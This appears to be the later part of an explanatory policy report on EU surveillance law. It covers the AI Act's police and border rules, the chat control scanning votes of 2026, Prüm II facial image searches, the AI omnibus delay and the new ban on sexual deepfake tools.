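None of these rules apply to AI systems used exclusively for national security. The Commission had proposed to exclude only military systems. At an ambassadors' meeting in November 2022, France insisted that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs", according to minutes Maggiore and colleagues obtained. Eight other governments later supported the exclusion. An unnamed source in Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues that this was one of the toughest battles and that Parliament had lost it.

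The Act's exclusion is clearer than the one in the Council's leaked text because it explicitly covers national security. The leaked text protected member states' powers over national security in general terms, but excluded only systems used exclusively for "military or defence purposes".

The Act's national security exclusion covers only systems used exclusively for that purpose, so a system that police also use for ordinary crime falls under the Act. Maggiore and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that police could now freely use AI surveillance on climate protests if they have national security concerns. The EU's Court of Justice has also limited what governments can call national security. Prabu and Wisniak (2026) explain in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* that the court links the term to threats that could seriously destabilise a country,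 such as terrorism, and has required a threat to be genuine and present or foreseeable. But those rulings were about keeping telephone and internet records, and how far they extend to AI is uncertain. The more practical difficulty is that a system outside the Act needs no registration or notification under it, so outsiders may never learn that they have something to challenge.

Parliament had more success with impact assessments, which the Commission had not proposed. By July 2023 the Council's presidency was asking governments whether they could accept them, according to Agence Europe's *Under ‘AI Act’, Council of the EU could accept European Parliament’s request*. The final Act requires public authorities, including police, to assess the risks to people's rights before they first use most high-risk systems, and to send the result to the market surveillance authority. LIBE had also wanted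 the results published. Other public authorities must put a summary in the public EU database, but police and border authorities register in a closed section without one. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records.

The Act regulates most border uses of AI rather than banning them. It classes lie detectors, risk assessments of travellers, tools for examining asylum and visa applications, and systems for identifying migrants as high-risk, so authorities may use them if other law permits it. Two people must normally confirm an RBI match separately before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. According to Statewatch's *Cop out*, eu-LISA, the agency that manages the EU's policing and migration databases, is building tools to profile travellers algorithmically.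 The 2024 Act gave AI components of those databases until the end of 2030 to comply, if they were in service before August 2027.

### Hungary's Pride ban and France's Olympic cameras

In March 2025 Hungary changed its laws so that police could ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who took part anyway. Participants risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about €500. Prabu and Wisniak, who work for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, think this may directly breach Article 5. Their organisation and two other civil liberties groups have urged the Commission to open infringement proceedings against Hungary.

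If the identification happens live, they have a strong case. Attending a banned march is not among the 16 listed crimes, and it is punishable by a fine, which is far below the four-year threshold. It also does not involve missing people or a terrorist threat. Hungary had not invoked national security when Prabu and Wisniak wrote in February 2026, and a peaceful march would be hard to fit into the court's definition of that term.

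The harder issue is whether the identification counts as live. Hungarian police send images to a state forensic institute, which compares them with official photographs. The Act treats a comparison as real-time if it happens without significant delay, and it counts short delays as real-time so that police cannot evade the ban by waiting a few minutes. But if the police wait until the next day, the comparison becomes "post" remote biometric identification, which is only classed as high-risk, and the duties for high-risk systems have been postponed. Parliament's 2023 text would have prevented both kinds of identification, because it allowed searches of recorded footage only for serious crimes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them.

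Parliament had already rejected, by 29 votes, a ban on behavioural surveillance that would have covered France's cameras at the 2024 Paris Olympics, so governments did not have to win this use back in the trilogue. The French government authorised software that watched crowds for abnormal behaviour and other signs of danger, such as abandoned bags or sudden surges. Prabu and Wisniak maintain that the Act prohibits this, but it is difficult to see which ban would apply. The French law did not allow facial recognition, so the system did not identify anyone, and Article 5 bans emotion recognition only at work and in education. The bans were also not yet in force that summer.

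## Has the committee held the same line in other surveillance laws and in the 2026 revision of the AI Act?

LIBE has only partly held its line. Its negotiators still want to limit companies' scanning of private messages to specific suspects and require a judge's approval, although Parliament as a whole let untargeted scanning resume in July 2026. On Prüm II, which lets police forces search one another's facial images, the committee accepted safeguards in place of the scientific evidence it had demanded in 2021. In the 2026 revision of the AI Act, it agreed to postpone the duties for police and border systems by sixteen months. It also won a ban, which governments wanted too, on tools that make sexual deepfakes.

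### Scanning private messages for child abuse images

The ePrivacy Directive, an EU law on the confidentiality of communications, has applied to messaging apps and webmail since December 2020. This left providers that were already scanning their users' messages for images of child sexual abuse without a clear legal basis. In 2021 Parliament and the Council created a temporary exemption that allowed the scanning but did not require it. They later extended it to 3 April 2026 as a stopgap until there was a permanent law, according to To Vima's *EU extends measure for SMS services to combat child sex abuse*.

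Finding known images is fairly simple. Software reduces each picture to a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of pictures already confirmed as abuse. New pictures are harder to detect, because a machine-learning model has to judge what they show. To detect grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online in order to abuse them, software has to interpret conversations.

The base-rate problem that LIBE raised about facial recognition in 2021 is worse here. Suppose people send a billion pictures, of which 1,000 show abuse that is not yet in any database. A model that detects 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 900 pictures of abuse and about a million innocent ones. Fingerprint matching makes far fewer mistakes, but it finds only pictures that somebody has already reported.

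In May 2022 the Commission proposed a permanent law, the CSA Regulation, which its critics call "chat control". It would have let authorities issue detection orders, which compel a service to scan and could have covered all of its users. The proposal included end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. To scan those, a company has to check them on the user's device before encryption or after decryption, which is known as client-side scanning.

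LIBE adopted its position in November 2023 by 51 votes to 2, with 1 abstention. It wanted to limit detection orders to people or groups whom there were reasonable grounds to suspect, and to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. A judicial authority would have to approve each order, which would be time-limited and used only as a last resort. The rapporteur was Javier Zarzalejos, a Spanish member of the EPP, the group that opposed most of LIBE's majority on facial recognition. One reason for the agreement may be that a judge can limit whose messages a company scans, which is not possible with cameras in public places.

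### The vote of 9 July 2026

When the temporary exemption was about to expire, Parliament at first supported a limited extension. On 11 March 2026, members voted by 458 to 103, with 63 abstentions, to extend it until August 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*. They also wanted a narrower scope and judicial approval. Talks with the Council failed, and on 26 March Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). The exemption lapsed on 3 April.

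The Council then sent Parliament its own version for a second reading. Members voted 331 to 304 to treat it as urgent, which shortened the time for committee work. HowTheyVote.eu's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* shows that 172 of the 175 EPP members who took part were in favour, as were 80 S&D members.

At second reading, Parliament needs an absolute majority of all its members to reject or amend the Council's text. On 9 July that meant 360 votes, so members who stayed away or abstained in effect helped the Council. The rejection failed even though members backed it by 314 to 276, with 17 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026). In March, 311 votes had been enough to stop the law.

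Parliament did reach the threshold for amendments that exclude messages that are, have been or will be end-to-end encrypted. In *The fight for child protection and online privacy continues*, Nikolaeva (2026) claimed credit for two of these amendments on behalf of Renew, which had opposed a further extension. The Council accepted the amended text on 23 July, although France recorded its "serious concern" about Parliament's change in a statement (Council of the EU, 2026).

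The result was narrower than the Council's text but much wider than Parliament's March position. Companies may again scan for known images without suspecting anyone, and may analyse text for signs of intended abuse, according to Leibniz-HBI's *EU Extends Voluntary Chat Control*. They do not need a judge's approval. The encryption amendment barely restricts existing practice, since providers cannot read end-to-end encrypted messages in transit anyway. It matters more for the future because it also covers messages that have yet to be encrypted, which appears to rule out client-side scanning.

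### Should companies scan everyone's messages?

The Council argues that voluntary scanning helps identify victims, assists investigations and stops abuse images from spreading, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*. Kerry Smith, head of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such images, called Parliament's March rejection "a devastating failure". In Daily Sabah's *EU lawmakers reject extension of child abuse detection rules*, Smith warned that every day without detection would mean more victims and more abuse material online. A coalition of child rights groups wants a permanent legal basis that also covers grooming.

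Opponents object to searching people who are not under suspicion. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens/EFA, says in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) that courts would strike down any text that allows mass surveillance. The German Bar Association objects that "voluntary" scanning is voluntary only for the company, since the person whose messages it scans has no choice. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that nearly 600 cybersecurity and privacy scientists have also urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning.

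The child protection case is strongest for known images, because the matching is accurate and each copy that stays online harms a real victim again. Under LIBE's alternative, a judge can approve a search only after somebody has come under suspicion. That is a serious weakness here, since police often first learn of an offender through a match. Detecting grooming could prevent abuse before any image exists, but it requires software to interpret the private conversations of many innocent people.

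Better evidence could narrow the disagreement. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), by the anoni.net community, a representative of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German civil liberties group, pointed out that the Commission's own assessment does not clearly establish whether voluntary scanning is proportionate.

### The legal position in December 2026

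The exemption restored in July, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, is in force until 3 April 2028. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, scan voluntarily. No company is under an EU detection order, because the permanent law that would create such orders is still in trilogue.

Parliament's negotiators want searches to target specific users, require a judge's approval and cover only known material. A German diplomatic cable of 18 November lists at least nine governments that want voluntary scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming. France and Hungary insist that it cover grooming. By June the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law, but a proposal from the Irish Council presidency, leaked on 1 December, would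 remove the explicit protection for such messages in the rules on voluntary scanning. Reuter reports that the German Bar Association has warned this could permit client-side scanning.

The committee's negotiators are divided. According to the cable, Zarzalejos had reached compromises with the Council that the shadow rapporteurs would not support. The presidency considered bypassing them and approaching the leaders of the political groups, though it denied having contacted them. Ambassadors discussed the file on 2 December, and the next trilogue is due on 8 December.

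The July vote has also weakened LIBE's bargaining position. After the exemption lapsed, governments needed Parliament's agreement before companies could lawfully scan again. Now companies can keep scanning until April 2028 even if the talks fail.

### Prüm II and the evidence on faces

LIBE gave up more of what it had asked for on facial images. In December 2021, the Commission proposed adding them to the Prüm system, two months after Parliament had asked it to wait for solid evidence of their reliability. Paulo Rangel, a Portuguese EPP member, led the work for LIBE, and Parliament approved the final law in February 2024.

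Under Prüm II, an investigator can send a picture of an unknown suspect through a central router to police databases in other member states. Each database returns a list of likely matches. A trained person must confirm a match before the other country releases a name and other basic details. Police may run face searches only for offences with a maximum sentence of at least one year in the requesting country, compared with four years for live facial recognition under the AI Act. The European Data Protection Supervisor had wanted to limit face searches to individual investigations of serious crimes.

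There was good evidence that face matching had improved. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology found in 2018 that the best software failed in 0.2% of searches of a large photograph database, down from 4% in 2014. But those tests mainly used good portraits, and a blurred still from a shop's security camera is harder to match. The tests also did not include the comparison with DNA and fingerprints that Parliament had requested.

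Connecting databases also produces more false matches, because each search covers more faces. Suppose software wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. A search of one million faces would produce about one false candidate on average, and a search of 30 million about 30. A stricter matching threshold reduces that number but misses more real suspects. The human check is therefore essential, though a person can also mistake one stranger for another, especially when the software has selected them because they look alike.

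LIBE could defend Prüm II as consistent with its opposition to mass surveillance, since police search records they already hold and do not scan passers-by. Prüm II is harder to reconcile with the moratorium in the 2021 resolution, which covered facial recognition for identifying suspects wherever police used it. By 2024 the committee had accepted that police could use their databases to identify people, subject to procedural limits, much as the EPP had proposed in 2021.

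### The AI omnibus

After the brief dispute over which committee should lead, IMCO and LIBE worked jointly on the AI omnibus, with Arba Kokalari and Michael McNamara as rapporteurs. The committees adopted their report on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted in European Parliament*.

Trilogue talks broke down in late April over high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, not over police use of AI. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May under which AI in machinery has to meet only the machinery rules, with safeguards to keep protection equivalent. Parliament finally approved the changes on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as The Sofia Globe's *European Parliament approves AI Act amendments, ‘nudifier’ ban* (2026) reports. Only 49 members had abstained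 in the vote on the original Act.

The omnibus moved the start of the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Glismann and Köver (2026) point out in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* that these systems include those for law enforcement and migration. The duties for AI built into products such as medical devices and toys now start on 2 August 2028.

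Supporters of the delay argued that technical standards and other help for companies were not ready. Without standards, a company that has to prove its system is accurate and robust may not know how authorities will measure that, and may spend money on the wrong tests. McNamara said the omnibus provided legal certainty while preserving the structure of the Act. Kokalari presented it more broadly as a way to reduce red tape and keep technology companies in Europe.

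According to Duball, McNamara said in 2025 that a delay to the rules for general-purpose models would be acceptable, but that a long one could deprive the law of "the momentum it needs to work".

Critics objected to the package for opposite reasons. The European consumer organisation BEUC opposed the machinery exception and a clause that apparently lets the Commission remove more systems from the Act without a new law. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thought the Act overregulated high-risk AI and complained that the omnibus had postponed the problem without solving it.

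The argument about missing standards is much weaker for police forces than for manufacturers. A force does not need a technical standard to write a fundamental rights impact assessment, or to ask a judge before it searches recorded footage for a suspect. These duties moved to December 2027 with the rest, although Parliament could have supported keeping their original date while giving manufacturers more time.

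The delay may last longer for systems that police already use. Under the 2024 Act, high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply if they are on the market or in use before the duties begin. A later start gives forces more time to bring in systems under that rule. High-risk systems introduced after the duties begin must comply at once, apart from some parts of the large EU databases. Statewatch's *EU’s secretive “security AI” plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report*, published before the omnibus, therefore overstated the transitional rules by calling them a "total exemption" until at least 2031 for authorities' high-risk systems.

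The omnibus's main new protection is a ban on sexual deepfake tools, which has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without consent. Providers may not sell such systems in the EU without adequate built-in safeguards against creating this material, and users may not use AI to create it. Calls for the ban grew after users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, created millions of non-consensual sexual images within days at the start of the year.

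Governments also supported this ban, so LIBE did not have to win them over. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban on AI* reports that France and Spain pushed to include it in the Council's negotiating mandate, with support from Germany and Slovakia. France had led the effort to weaken the Act's police bans in 2023, but the new ban restricts companies and private users and does not deny police forces any power they were asking for.

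The IMCO–LIBE working group that McNamara co-chairs follows how the Commission and governments put the Act into practice, and lets members question officials. It cannot change the law or punish anyone who breaks it, and it has had little visible effect on police AI. Much of the early implementation work concerned general-purpose models and their codes of practice, while most of the duties for police systems had not yet taken effect.

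### Five other laws

The committee's record elsewhere is also mixed. The newest of the other surveillance laws is a directive on child abuse offences. Negotiators reached a deal on it on 22 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026).

| Law | What it does | Comparison with LIBE's 2021 position |
|---|---|---|
| Europol's 2022 mandate | Lets the EU police agency analyse large datasets that may include people with no known link to crime, and use personal data to develop AI tools | Looser, though it created a fundamental rights officer. Statewatch warns that training on police data can reinforce bias |
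| ETIAS, a travel permit scheme under a 2018 law | Checks visa-free travellers automatically against databases and risk indicators; AI components of the large EU border databases in service before August 2027 have until the end of 2030 to comply with the AI Act | Looser on profiling, though officials must review applications that the system flags |
| Terrorist content regulation, 2021 | Makes platforms remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order | Consistent, since platforms have no general duty to monitor users or filter uploads |
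| Violence against women directive, 2024 | Makes it a crime to share sexual deepfakes without consent if this is likely to cause serious harm | Punishes individual offenders and adds no mass surveillance |
| Child abuse directive, agreed in June 2026 | Adds offences such as distributing abuse manuals, raises maximum penalties and gives victims longer to report | Strengthens criminal law and leaves the dispute over message scanning to the CSA Regulation |
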